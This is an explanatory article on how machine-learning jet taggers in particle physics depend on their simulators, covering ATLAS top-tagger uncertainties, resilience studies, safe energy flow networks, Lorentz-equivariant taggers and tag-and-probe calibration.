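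These choices affect how many particles a jet contains. *Reweighting and Analysing Event Generator Systematics by Neural Networks on High-Level Features* (2025) reports that this number often differs significantly between simulators. One extra soft particle changes it, and physicists cannot predict it reliably from the theory of gluon radiation. The difference is larger for gluon jets than for top-quark jets, which consist mainly of quark jets, whose simulation physicists have tuned better. The number of particles is also a good indicator of a jet's origin, so using it improves a tagger a lot.

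### ATLAS's comparison of six top taggers

When a top quark moves fast enough, the three quarks from its decay end up in one wide jet with three cores. For *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, the ATLAS collaboration trained six networks to separate such jets from ordinary light-quark and gluon jets. The top jets came from simulated decays of the Z′ boson, a hypothetical particle used only as a source of fast top quarks. Pythia generated all the training events, and Geant4 simulated the detector. ATLAS used about 9 million jets for training and 3.8 million for testing.

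One network received 15 quantities that physicists had designed to describe a jet's shape. The other five received the jet's individual constituents, up to 80 per jet in most cases.

| Network | Input | AUC | Background rejection at 50% signal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | Picture of the jet | 0.872 | 18 |
| Energy flow network | Constituents, weighted by momentum | 0.894 | 24 |
| Expert-quantity network | 15 designed quantities | 0.937 | 47 |
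| Dense network | Plain list of constituents | 0.945 | 73 |
| Particle flow network | Unordered set of constituents | 0.950 | 93 |
| ParticleNet | Constituents linked to their neighbours | 0.961 | 156 |

ParticleNet accepts far fewer background jets than the expert-quantity network, about 64 out of 10,000 compared with about 212, even though their AUCs are similar.

ATLAS then ran the trained networks on altered versions of the simulation and measured how the background rejection changed. To imitate errors in the detector model, it removed some tracks, shifted the momenta of others, and shifted or blurred the energies and positions of deposits in the calorimeter (the part of the detector that measures energy). It based the size of each change on separate measurements of how well it understands its detector.

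For top jets, ATLAS compared two samples with the same hard-collision calculation, one showered and hadronised by Pythia and the other by Herwig. It found the threshold that kept 50% of top jets in each sample, applied both thresholds to the background, and took the difference in rejection as the uncertainty. Because the shower and the hadronisation change together, ATLAS could not tell from this comparison which matters more. For background jets, it tested the two separately, comparing Herwig's angular shower with an alternative shower in the same program, and cluster with string hadronisation inside Sherpa, a third simulator. A later ATLAS study, *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025), also used several versions of Herwig to see the effect of the shower alone. The top-tagging study also doubled and halved the energy scales that the shower calculation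 requires but the theory does not fix.

The physics variations mattered much more than the detector variations for every network that used constituents. In most momentum ranges, the largest single source of uncertainty was the difference between Pythia and Herwig for top jets. ParticleNet was more sensitive to both kinds of variation than the energy flow network, at least partly because the energy flow network is designed to give little weight to low-momentum particles. Networks that rejected more background had larger total uncertainties, except for ResNet 50, which had poor rejection and a large uncertainty.

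A tagger with larger uncertainties can still be the better one. ParticleNet's rejection would have to be about 70% lower on real jets than in simulation to match the expert-quantity network's simulated rejection. ATLAS is concerned that some of the advantage seen in simulation may not exist in data. A scale factor would correct the measured rates for such a loss but would not restore the lost separation between signal and background.

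The uncertainties are approximate. The two top-quark samples contained too few jets with momenta above 1.5 TeV, so ATLAS assigned those jets the largest uncertainty it had measured at lower momenta. It also ignored some detector effects, such as the merging of neighbouring energy deposits, and warned against using the numbers in a physics analysis.

### The comparison with real jets

ATLAS checked its method on the expert-quantity network. It measured that network's efficiency on real top jets using events with a top quark and its antiparticle. In every momentum range, the efficiency in data differed from the efficiency in simulation by no more than the uncertainty derived from simulation alone. Kevin Greif, who worked on the study, adds in his 2026 thesis, *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the $Z$+jets Differential Cross Section*, that the scale factor was below 1 throughout,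 so the tagger was less efficient on data than in simulation.

The ATLAS paper defines the scale factor as simulation over data, which would reverse that conclusion. Greif's reading is more plausible. Physicists multiply simulated event counts by scale factors to make them match data, so the data efficiency must be the numerator. One would also expect a tagger trained on simulation to perform best on simulation.

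This check supports the method for one network, but not for the constituent-based networks whose larger uncertainties are the study's main finding. ATLAS has tested several generations of bottom-jet taggers on data, and these tests provide better evidence on that point. Greif reports that in simulation, GN2 lets through about a fifth as many light jets as the previous tagger, but that the difference between data and simulation and the uncertainty on the scale factors have both grown.

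ATLAS and CMS have accepted this tradeoff. One of their main goals is to observe pairs of Higgs bosons, which are so rare that the small number of events limits the search more than the scale factors do. GN2 improved the projected sensitivity by up to 30% in the channels that rely most on bottom-jet tagging. In a measurement with many events, a weaker but steadier tagger might give a more accurate result.

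### Resilience and accuracy

Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, studied the same trade-off with many more networks. They trained each network on Pythia jets, tested it on both Pythia and Herwig jets, and measured its resilience by the percentage difference between the two AUCs, where a smaller difference means higher resilience. One task was to separate quark jets from gluon jets, and the other was to separate top jets from both. All the jets had transverse momenta between 500 and 550 GeV, and there was no detector simulation.

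They varied the size of each type of network, from a single neuron per layer up to transformers, and plotted AUC against resilience. The Pareto frontier in their title is the set of taggers that no other tagger beats on both measures. The more complex networks on the frontier had higher AUCs but lower resilience. For top tagging, many networks had almost the same AUC but very different resilience, so some of the complexity made the tagger more dependent on Pythia while barely improving its AUC.

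Counting particles separated quark jets from gluon jets surprisingly well. Simulators often predict different counts, but the counts still gave a better combination of AUC and resilience than energy flow networks alone. A quantity that is hard to predict can still be worth using if it separates the two kinds of jet well enough.

Gambhir and colleagues also tried to beat the frontier with knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the scores of a large one instead of the true labels. Many of the small networks improved, but none got past the frontier. In the examples they plotted, distillation did better than a simple average of the small and large networks' scores.

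### Estimating a quark fraction

A difference in AUC does not directly give the size of the error in a measurement, so Gambhir and colleagues used two networks from the frontier to estimate the fraction κ of jets in a mixed sample that came from quarks. Both were particle flow networks, one with 50 nodes per layer and the other with 250.

Physicists can convert a classifier's score for a jet x into r(x), the likelihood ratio of quark to gluon. The best estimate of κ is the value that maximises

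$$\sum_i \log\left[\kappa\, r(x_i) + (1-\kappa)\right],$$

where the sum runs over the jets in the sample. They made samples with true fractions of 0.50 and 0.25 from each simulator. Both networks had learned from Pythia alone, so the Herwig samples played the part of real data.

| Network | True fraction | Pythia jets | Herwig jets | Herwig jets, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.50 | 0.490 ± 0.005 | 0.296 ± 0.007 | 0.529 ± 0.006 |
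| Small | 0.50 | 0.504 ± 0.013 | 0.336 ± 0.016 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.253 ± 0.005 | 0.125 ± 0.005 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.258 ± 0.013 | 0.157 ± 0.014 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

Both networks estimated the quark fraction almost correctly on Pythia jets but were badly wrong on Herwig jets. When half the Herwig jets came from quarks, the large network's estimate was 0.296 and the small network's was 0.336. A closure test on Pythia would not have revealed this problem in either network.

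A simplified version of the estimate shows where the error comes from. Suppose physicists use only the average score. If quark jets average m_q and gluon jets average m_g in Pythia, a sample with average m has an estimated quark fraction of

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{m - m_g}{m_q - m_g}.$$

If switching to Herwig shifts every average by δ, the estimate shifts by δ divided by m_q − m_g. For a large network with averages of 0.75 for quarks and 0.25 for gluons (all these numbers are invented), a shift of −0.10 moves the estimate by −0.20. For a small network with averages of 0.70 and 0.30, which separates the jets less well, the same shift would move the estimate by −0.25. The small network's error is smaller only if its scores shift less; a shift of −0.06, for example, would give an error of −0.15. A less accurate network is therefore less biased only if it loses proportionally more of its sensitivity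 to the simulator than of its ability to separate quarks from gluons, and the small network seems to have done so. A likely reason is that the large network had learned finer correlations among the particles, which differ more between the two programs.

Gambhir and colleagues then calibrated the estimates. They trained more networks to tell Pythia jets from Herwig jets and used their output to reweight one sample to resemble the other. They counted a calibrated result as unbiased if it lay within two standard errors of the true value. The small network's results met this criterion for both samples, and the large network's results met it for neither.

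The small network passed and the large one failed in large part because the small network's error bars were wider. For the 50% sample, their errors were similar, at 0.022 for the small network and 0.029 for the large one, but these were 1.3 and 4.8 standard errors respectively. With the large network's error bar of 0.006, the small network's estimate would have been 3.7 standard errors from the truth, and it would have failed too. The 25% sample is stronger evidence for the small network, because its error there was 0.018 and the large network's was 0.055. The uncalibrated estimates also favour the small network, by a little over two standard errors in each sample.

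Those error bars are for the average over ten retrained networks. If they are ordinary standard errors, single-network results scatter about three times as widely, by roughly 0.05 for the small network and 0.02 for the large one in the 50% sample. Someone who trained only one network would then usually get closer to 0.50 with the large network, even though it is biased. For the 25% sample, the small network would still be better.

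The reweighting networks had the same architecture as the classifier they corrected, so part of the remaining bias may come from the reweighting. Calibration would also be harder with real jets, because the true quark fraction of a real sample is unknown. The example shows convincingly that a tagger can pass every test on its own simulator and still misestimate a true quark fraction of 0.50 by 0.2. It gives weaker evidence that a smaller network solves the problem.

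### From fast to full detector simulation

Physicists can also keep the shower program and change the detector simulation. Kumari and Sarkar (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z'→tt̄ Search*, trained seven top taggers on JetClass, a public collection of simulated jets, and applied them without retraining to simulated events from CMS. Both datasets use Pythia 8 for the shower and hadronisation. JetClass uses Delphes, a fast program that blurs particle energies instead of following each particle through the detector. The CMS events use Geant4 and include pileup, the extra proton collisions that overlap with the one being studied. They cover a wider range of jet momenta, 400 to 1,600 GeV instead of 500 to 1,000.

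Every tagger's AUC fell by 0.065 to 0.085, with ParticleNet's going from 0.982 to 0.897. Much of this loss came from a change in the jets themselves. All the top jets in JetClass contain all three quarks from the decay, but in the CMS sample only 44% do at the lowest Z′ mass, rising to 74% at the highest. When Kumari and Sarkar kept only the jets with all three quarks, the AUCs at the lowest mass were between 0.953 and 0.988. Pileup had a modest effect.

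The taggers ranked in mostly the same order on both samples, with three transformers best and a boosted decision tree worst. The gap between the best transformer and the tree grew from 0.024 to 0.041. The more powerful taggers were at least as robust to the change as the weaker ones, unlike in ATLAS's study. The two results are compatible, since Kumari and Sarkar did not change the shower or hadronisation model, and ATLAS found the taggers most sensitive to those changes.

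Taggers do not always rank the same in full simulation as in fast simulation. ResNet 50 was among the best in an earlier comparison that used Delphes but came last in ATLAS's study. ATLAS suspects that the network's evenly spaced pixels fit badly with the uneven cells of the real calorimeter, which Delphes does not model. The two image-based networks that Kumari and Sarkar tested stayed in the middle of the ranking.

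### Errors that simulators share

If Pythia and Herwig are wrong in the same way, comparing them will not reveal the error. Suppose both produce 10% too few soft particles at some angle from the jet's centre. A tagger that uses those particles would score the same on jets from both programs and still misclassify real jets.

The programs are likely to share errors because they share approximations. van Beekveld and colleagues explain that showers usually treat the number of colour charges as very large, although it is three, and average over the particles' spins. Improvements on both exist, and Herwig offers some of them. Physicists also tune both programs to measured data, which can make their predictions more alike without making either more accurate for unmeasured quantities.

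The difference between two programs is therefore a rough guide to the uncertainty, and the truth may not lie between them or even near them. Ghosh and Nachman showed in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021) that training a classifier to reduce this difference can make it a much worse guide.

One study used adversarial training, which Baalouch and colleagues applied to the LHCb data, to make a classifier's scores on Pythia and Herwig jets harder to tell apart. The classifier used seven jet properties to separate jets of W bosons from ordinary jets. At a threshold that kept 10% of W jets, the background rejection of a classifier trained without this technique differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. Adversarial training reduced the difference to about 20%, but also lowered background rejection.

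Ghosh and Nachman then tested both classifiers on Sherpa, which they had not used in training. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both. Without this test, a physicist would have halved the stated uncertainty even though the classifier's dependence on the simulator had barely changed. The failure is more striking because Sherpa, like Herwig, uses a cluster model, though a different version of it.

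In a second example, the task was to separate events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets. Physicists usually estimate the effect of leaving higher-order terms out of a calculation by varying an arbitrary energy scale by a factor of two. Ghosh and Nachman trained a classifier to ignore this variation, which cut its sensitivity to the scale by at least half. They then compared its results on the simple calculation with its results on a more precise one that included the next terms. The results differed by at least as much as they had without this training, and the classifier's overall background rejection had dropped by about half.

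Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, because the training would always leave out some other possible variation. Ghosh and Nachman advise against training away theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of them. Their objection does not apply in the same way to a network like the energy flow network, whose designers restricted the information it could use without fitting it to the difference between Pythia and Herwig. A small difference is therefore still independent evidence of robustness. It would stop being independent if physicists tried hundreds of designs and kept the one with the smallest difference.

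### Remedies that use real data

A safer approach is to reduce the difference between simulation and real data directly. Physicists can test such a correction by using a second simulator in place of real data, because they then know the right answer. *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets* (2025) reweights simulated jets according to the momentum and angle of the emissions inside them, and tests the method by reweighting Pythia jets to resemble Herwig jets. For W jets, the method worked well on the quantities used in W tagging.

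*MACK* (Sheldon, Rankin and Harris, 2025) changes how the classifier represents jets and leaves the simulated jets themselves unaltered. The method matches simulated jets with jets from the data that have a similar pattern of energy. The distance between two jets measures how much energy would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A network then learns to give matched jets similar internal descriptions. Additional terms in the training keep the descriptions varied, because otherwise the network could simply describe every jet identically. An ordinary classifier then learns from these descriptions, using labelled simulated jets. The method doesn't require labels for the real jets or knowledge of what is wrong with the simulation.

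For the main test, Sheldon and colleagues simulated both samples with Pythia, using two different tunes and no real data. The mismatch was therefore probably milder than the one between Pythia and Herwig. The task was to separate jets of a light Z′ boson from ordinary jets. They also tried fine-tuning, in which the matched network keeps learning while the classifier trains on the labelled sample.

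| | Ordinary classifier | MACK | MACK, brief fine-tuning | MACK, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on the training tune | 0.911 | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| AUC on the other tune | 0.906 | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Background passing at 30% signal efficiency | 0.53% | 0.84% | 0.59% | 0.56% |
| Relative change in that background between tunes | 25% | 8.5% | 7.9% | 13% |
| The same change at 50% signal efficiency | 15% | 7.6% | 12% | 17% |

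Without fine-tuning, MACK cut the change in background between tunes from 25% to 8.5% at the stricter threshold, but it let through over 50% more background. Brief fine-tuning recovered most of the performance and kept the benefit at that threshold. At the looser threshold, the remaining improvement, from 15% to 12%, was within the statistical errors. Full fine-tuning removed the improvement altogether, presumably because the network had time to relearn the peculiarities of the labelled sample.

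None of the versions had a higher AUC than the ordinary classifier on the second tune, which stood in for the data. In this test, MACK reduced the necessary correction without improving the tagger's performance. But Sheldon and colleagues found an improvement in a deliberately extreme test, where a classifier trained to separate light-quark jets from W jets had to separate gluon jets from Z jets.

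Unlike the adversarial training that Ghosh and Nachman criticised, MACK is meant to learn from real jets rather than from a second theory. Testing it raises a similar problem, however. The method trains on background jets in the data, so good agreement on those jets is partly a result of the training. Signal jets from the second tune were not used in training and provide a more independent check. At a threshold that let through 10% of the background, the signal efficiency changed by 2.5% between tunes for the ordinary classifier and by 1.3% for MACK without fine-tuning. Each number has an error of up to 1 percentage point, so the test does not establish that MACK made the signal efficiency more stable.

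## Jet taggers built to obey principles of physics

Comparing Pythia with Herwig cannot reveal an error that both programs share. But some principles of physics hold whichever simulator is used, and physicists can either test whether a trained tagger obeys them or design the tagger so that it must. Researchers have built jet taggers around two such principles: infrared and collinear safety, which comes from calculations with the strong force, and Lorentz symmetry, which comes from special relativity.

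### Infrared and collinear safety

A quantity calculated from a jet is infrared safe if adding a particle of vanishing energy does not change it. It is collinear safe if it does not change when one particle splits into two that share its energy and travel in the same direction. Physicists usually want both properties, and "safe" below means both.

Suppose a jet contains a 100 GeV particle at an angle of 0.1 from the jet's axis and a 50 GeV particle at an angle of 0.2. Multiplying each energy by its angle and adding gives 100 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.2 = 20. If the 100 GeV particle splits into 60 and 40 GeV particles moving in the same direction, the sum becomes 60 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.2, which is still 20, but the number of particles rises from two to three. An extra particle of 0.001 GeV at an angle of 0.3 would add only 0.0003 to the sum but would raise the count by one. Of these two measures,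 only the energy-weighted sum is therefore safe. To be safe, the weighting must be linear in energy. The sum of the squared energies, for instance, falls from 12,500 to 7,700 when the particle splits.

Theorists care about safety because the strong force makes soft and collinear radiation extremely likely. The probability that a quark radiates a gluon of energy E at angle θ is roughly proportional to

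$$\frac{dE}{E}\,\frac{d\theta}{\theta},$$

which adds up to infinity as either E or θ goes to zero. The calculation also contains infinite negative corrections to the probability that the quark radiates nothing. The two infinities cancel if the quantity has the same value with and without the extra gluon, which is why Garcia Caffaro, Moult and Shimmin (2025), in *Energy-Energy Flow Networks*, call safety a necessary condition for calculating a quantity as a series of corrections. For a particle count, one infinity belongs to jets with three particles and the other to jets with two, so nothing cancels.

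### Energy flow and particle flow networks

Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2018), in *Energy Flow Networks*, designed a tagger that is safe however someone trains it. Its score is

$$F\!\left(\sum_i z_i\,\Phi(\hat p_i)\right),$$

where z_i is particle i's share of the jet's transverse momentum and p̂_i is its direction. The neural network Φ turns each direction into a list of numbers, 256 of them in the largest version. The tagger multiplies each list by z_i and adds the lists together, and a second network, F, turns the total into a score.

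If a particle splits into two with fractions λ and 1 − λ of its momentum, the two contribute λzΦ + (1 − λ)zΦ, which equals the original zΦ. A particle whose z goes to zero contributes nothing. In both cases, F receives the same total and gives the same score. Komiske and colleagues also argued the converse, that a formula of this type can approximate any safe quantity as closely as one likes if the list is long enough. The form is still restrictive in practice. *Hypergraphs in LHC Phenomenology* (2023) points out that the network can directly extract only sums over single particles, so F has to reconstruct any relation between two particles from those sums.

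The particle flow network drops the weighting:

$$F\!\left(\sum_i \Phi(p_i)\right).$$

Here p_i can include the particle's momentum, charge and type, and Φ can depend on them in any way. If Φ equals 1 for every particle, the sum is the particle count, so this network can use unsafe information.

On Pythia jets without detector simulation, the energy flow network separated quark jets from gluon jets with an AUC of 0.882. The particle flow network, which can also use information that is not infrared and collinear safe, reached 0.891, or 0.905 when it also received each particle's type. The particle count alone reached 0.840, compared with 0.740 for the jet's mass, which is a safe quantity. Gluons radiate more than quarks do, so the difference in counts reflects real physics, even though simulators disagree about its size.

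The energy flow network performs slightly worse but is easier to inspect, because Φ depends only on a direction and physicists can draw it as a picture. Komiske and colleagues trained a version with just two numbers per particle and found that one measured energy very close to the jet's axis and the other measured energy farther out. They wrote simple formulas for both numbers and for F, and these formulas classified jets almost as well as the network did. The exact shapes of the learned functions varied between training runs.

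### A safe network that detects hadronisation

Safety guarantees that the infinities cancel, but the calculated answer may still be far from the truth, because the calculation stops before hadronisation, the stage that no one can derive from first principles. Bright-Thonney, Nachman and Thaler (2023) showed in *Safe but Incalculable* that hadronisation can change safe quantities substantially even at high energy, where physicists often assume the change is small.

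Physicists simulated quark and gluon jets with Pythia, saved each jet before and after hadronisation, and trained an energy flow network to tell the two versions apart. Its AUC was 0.96, though it should have done little better than guessing if hadronisation had little effect on infrared- and collinear-safe quantities. Even a version that computed only one number per particle reached 0.90 for quark jets and 0.91 for gluon jets. The network satisfied infrared and collinear safety exactly, but its score depended mainly on hadronisation, the least understood part of the simulation.

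The loophole is that collinear safety applies only when the angle between the two particles is exactly zero. Consider the safe quantity

$$\lambda^{(\beta)} = \sum_i z_i\,\theta_i^{\,\beta},$$

where θ_i is a particle's angle from the axis and β is positive. A particle at an angle of 0.01 contributes 0.01 times its momentum share if β = 1, but 0.63 times its share if β = 0.1. With a small β, tiny shifts in direction near the axis change the result a great deal, and hadronisation produces such shifts. The one-number network had learned something similar: its Φ rose to a peak within an angle of about 0.02 in jets with a radius of 1.

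Bright-Thonney and colleagues closed the loophole with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steeply Φ and F can vary. Φ can differ between two directions by at most a chosen constant L times the angular distance between them, and a similar rule applies to F. With L = 1, moving a particle by 0.01 can change Φ by at most 0.01. The scores of two jets can then differ by at most RL² times the distance between the jets, using the same energy-moving distance that MACK uses to match jets, where R is the jet radius. The constrained network had an AUC of only 0.55 for quark jets and 0.54 for gluon jets, so it could barely detect hadronisation.

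The constrained network separated quark jets from gluon jets less well than the ordinary energy flow network and no better than λ⁽¹⁾, a single formula. A larger L would recover some performance but weaken the guarantee.

The AUC of 0.96 is also a worst case, since the researchers trained the network specifically to detect hadronisation. An energy flow network trained on quark and gluon jets before hadronisation lost only a little performance when tested on jets after hadronisation, while a particle flow network lost more. Ordinary training therefore seems to make safe networks somewhat robust, which fits what Gambhir and colleagues found, that such networks depend less on the choice of simulator.

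Garcia Caffaro and colleagues reached a similar result for jets from Z bosons. They measured how much each network's score changed when they undid hadronisation, and the safe networks' scores changed least. They also extended the energy flow network to pairs of particles. With the jet's momentum added as an input, this safe network had an AUC of 0.979, against 0.980 for its unsafe counterpart, which eliminated most of the loss in performance from requiring safety.

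In a simplified search for Z bosons, they then set the background uncertainty to a tenth of the change in background caused by hadronisation. ParticleNet and the particle flow network lost much of their sensitivity, while the safe networks lost considerably less. This result followed partly from the assumed uncertainty, which was proportional to the effect that safe networks resist. The unsafe pair network also did unexpectedly well, so a network can be robust without being safe.

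### Building a tagger around Lorentz symmetry

Under special relativity, the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, whichever way they face. Changing to the viewpoint of a moving observer is called a boost. Boosts and rotations change the energy and direction of every particle in a jet, but not the kind of particle the jet came from.

They also leave certain combinations of energy and momentum unchanged. For two particles with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta **p**₁ and **p**₂, the Minkowski product is

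$$\langle p_1,p_2\rangle = E_1E_2-\mathbf p_1\cdot\mathbf p_2.$$

If two massless particles, each with an energy of 50 GeV, fly in opposite directions, the product of their four-momenta is 50 × 50 + 50 × 50 = 5,000. An observer moving along their line at 60% of the speed of light measures energies of 100 and 25 GeV, but the product is still 100 × 25 + 100 × 25 = 5,000.

LorentzNet, which Gong, Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Efficient Lorentz Equivariant Graph Neural Network for Jet Tagging*, builds its score from such products. For each pair of particles, a small network computes a number list m_ij from their Minkowski products and from properties such as mass. The tagger then updates the energy–momentum vector x_i of each particle:

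$$x_i' = x_i + c\sum_j \phi(m_{ij})\,x_j,$$

where c is a constant and φ is another small network that outputs one number. If someone boosts the jet, the products stay the same, so every φ(m_ij) stays the same. Each new vector is a weighted sum of the old ones, so it changes exactly as if someone had boosted it directly. This property is equivariance. After six rounds of updates, LorentzNet calculates the score only from quantities that boosts and rotations leave unchanged, so the score does not change either.

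Later designs reach the same goal in other ways. L-GATr, a transformer, represents particles with geometric objects that change by fixed rules under boosts and rotations, and L-GATr-slim keeps only ordinary numbers and vectors. *Lorentz Local Canonicalization* (2025) describes LLoCa, a method that can convert existing taggers. A small equivariant network picks a frame of reference for each particle, and the tagger works with the particles as they appear in those frames. The converted versions of ParticleNet and the Particle Transformer (ParT) beat the originals without further tuning, but require some extra computation.

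### Accuracy and training data

*Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) collected results on a standard top-tagging benchmark with 1.2 million simulated training jets. ParT receives masses and angular distances for pairs of particles, which make the symmetry easier to learn, but its design does not enforce it.

| Tagger | Lorentz symmetry | Accuracy | Background rejection at 30% signal efficiency |
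|---|---|---|---|
| ParticleNet | Not built in | 0.940 | 1,615 ± 93 |
| Ordinary transformer | Not built in | 0.939 | 1,613 ± 118 |
| ParT | Encouraged | 0.940 | 1,602 ± 81 |
| LorentzNet | Built in | 0.942 | 2,195 ± 173 |
| PELICAN | Built in | 0.943 | 2,250 ± 75 |
| LLoCa transformer | Built in | 0.942 | 2,150 ± 130 |
| L-GATr | Built in | 0.942 | 2,240 ± 70 |
| L-GATr-slim | Built in | 0.942 | 2,264 ± 93 |

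The accuracies differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, but at the strict threshold L-GATr accepts about 4.5 background jets in 10,000 and ParticleNet about 6.2. LorentzNet and PELICAN have about 0.2 million adjustable parameters, half as many as ParticleNet. Symmetric networks also need fewer training examples. When Gong and colleagues retrained LorentzNet and ParticleNet on 5%, 1% and 0.5% (6,000 jets) of the training set, LorentzNet's performance fell less than ParticleNet's.

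To test whether more data removes the advantage, Favaro and colleagues trained transformers of up to five sizes on collections of roughly 100 million jets, then extrapolated the test loss, a measure of average error, to an infinitely large network. For top jets in ATLAS's full detector simulation, the extrapolated loss was 0.234 for the ordinary transformer and 0.220 for L-GATr-slim, which enforces the symmetry. ParT, which encourages the symmetry without enforcing it, achieved most of the same improvement, with a loss of 0.222.

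For bottom and charm jets, the ordinary transformer and L-GATr-slim had almost identical limits of 0.4203 and 0.4198, respectively. Flavour taggers rely mainly on how far a particle's track passes from the collision point. The networks take these distances as plain numbers, so building in the symmetry of the energies and momenta helps little.

### Boosting and rotating the inputs

Physicists can test any trained tagger for Lorentz symmetry by transforming its input jets and comparing the scores. In *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) applied five random transformations to 200 jets from the top-tagging benchmark. They measured the relative change in each tagger's raw output, the number that the tagger converts into a probability.

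| Tagger | AUC | Change in raw output |
|---|---|---|
| L-GATr | 0.9869 | 0.5% |
| L-GATr-slim | 0.9867 | 0.4% |
| LLoCa transformer | 0.9867 | 13% |
| Ordinary transformer | 0.9856 | 120% |
| ParT | 0.9857 | 334% |

Taggers with nearly equal AUCs can therefore behave very differently under the symmetry. For the three equivariant taggers, the test mainly checks the software, because the expected result follows from the mathematics. The check was still useful for LLoCa, which is exactly symmetric in theory but showed a 13% change. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this change to rounding errors in LLoCa's calculation of the frames of reference.

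The large changes in the other two taggers are harder to interpret. A relative change can be large when the raw output is close to zero. If the output rises from 0.1 to 0.3, it changes by 200%, but the probability rises only from 52% to 57%. Random transformations can also produce jets unlike any in the training data, and a tagger that fails on those may still work well on the jets that a detector records. A test limited to the range of real jets would better measure a tagger's reliability.

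L-GATr and L-GATr-slim also had an advantage in this test. Both receive extra vectors that mark the direction of the beam, and Agarwal and colleagues transformed these vectors along with the jet. In an experiment the beam stays fixed, so the small changes in the table do not show that either tagger would give a jet the same score if only the jet were rotated.

### Detectors, and artefacts that respect the symmetry

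These taggers need the beam direction because an experiment does not have the full symmetry. The beam singles out one direction, which leaves only rotations around it and boosts along it. The detector's cells, gaps and thresholds break those symmetries too, and after detector simulation no exact continuous symmetry remains. The extra vectors make the symmetry a starting assumption that training can override, so an equivariant network can learn how the detector breaks it, but it can also learn false patterns that depend on direction.

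ATLAS used a simpler approximation in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*. Before training, it shifted each jet so that the particle with the most transverse momentum lay at the origin, rotated the jet to put the particle with the second most on a fixed axis, and reflected it if necessary to put the particle with the third most on a fixed side. This preprocessing removes differences in position and orientation that should hardly matter, and it works with any network.

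A network that obeys Lorentz symmetry exactly can still learn a simulator artefact. For example, if a simulator gives background jets masses that are 5% too low, the network can use that error to recognise background without breaking the symmetry, because a jet's mass is the same for every observer. Pythia and Herwig both follow special relativity, and many of the differences between them, such as the number of particles in a jet, are also the same for every observer.

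Favaro and colleagues tested whether Lorentz symmetry makes a tagger less dependent on its simulator by repeating ATLAS's comparisons between simulators. The equivariant taggers rejected more background than the ordinary transformer, but their modelling uncertainties were a few percentage points larger. These taggers showed roughly the same trade-off between performance and uncertainty that ATLAS had found. The samples were small and the results noisy, but they give no sign that the symmetry reduces this dependence.

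The symmetry also doesn't determine how a network reaches its score. Agarwal and colleagues trained L-GATr three times from different random starting points and obtained almost identical AUCs. When they switched off the internal channels that carry vectors, the AUC fell by 0.81 in one copy and by 0.24 and 0.22 in the others. Switching off channels puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, so the sizes of these drops mean little, but the three copies evidently relied on those channels to different degrees.

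### Imposing a principle or learning from data

Konar, Ngairangbam and Spannowsky (2021), in *Energy-weighted Message Passing*, argue that infrared and collinear safety makes a network easier to explain and more robust against theoretical uncertainties. Opponents of such constraints can reply that a large enough network will learn whatever is true in the principle while keeping useful information, such as particle counts, that the principle would exclude.

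Pre-training, in which a network learns from a large general collection of jets before its final task, gives some support to this reply. Pre-training on 100 million jets raised ParT's rejection on the top-tagging benchmark from about 1,600 to 2,766 ± 130, higher than any equivariant tagger reached without pre-training. L-GATr-slim, which is similar in size, reached 2,927 ± 70 with the same pre-training, so its lead over ParT shrank from about 40% to about 6%, which is within the errors. OmniLearned-L, a much larger network without built-in Lorentz symmetry, had the highest rejection, 3,486 ± 157, after training on about a billion jets.

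But nearly all of these jets are simulated, so a network trained on more of them also learns the simulator's mistakes more precisely. A principle of physics is valuable partly because it does not come from the simulator. Imposing Lorentz symmetry loses little real information if the network has the beam direction as an input, and it improves top tagging even with 100 million jets. However, it does not protect against the modelling errors that worry physicists most.

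Requiring safety addresses those errors more directly but sacrifices more performance, so whether to impose it depends on the use. A physicist who wants to compare a tagger's score with a theoretical calculation needs a safe tagger, preferably one with a limit on how steeply its score can vary. In a search where physicists can measure the efficiency on real jets, an unsafe tagger that counts particles may well be the better choice.

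## Real events whose identity is known: LEP jets, NOvA neutrinos and Auger cosmic rays

ATLAS measures its bottom-jet tagger's efficiency on real jets from top-quark decays. Other experiments use other sources of labelled events, which vary widely in how closely they resemble the events of interest.

### Tag-and-probe

Some particles can decay into a matching pair, as when a Z boson decays into a muon and an antimuon. If physicists find one track that is almost certainly a muon, and a second track that combines with it to give the mass of the Z boson, the second is very probably a muon too. They call the first track the tag and the second the probe. They select the tag with strict requirements and the probe without using the classifier, so the share of probes that the classifier accepts is its efficiency on real muons. They then measure the efficiency in the same way on simulated Z decays.

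Suppose the classifier accepts 7,000 of 10,000 real probes and 7,500 of 10,000 simulated ones. The efficiencies are 70% and 75%, so the scale factor (data over simulation) is 0.70/0.75 = 0.933. Its statistical error is about 0.008, so the difference from 1 is not due to chance. If the simulation predicts that 600 signal events will pass the classifier, physicists correct the prediction to 560.

Wrong labels would distort this result. Suppose 500 of the real probes are not muons, and the classifier accepts 100 of them. It then accepts 6,900 of the 9,500 muons, or 72.6%, and the correct scale factor is 0.968. The mislabeled probes caused about half of the apparent disagreement, so physicists have to estimate how many there are and subtract them.

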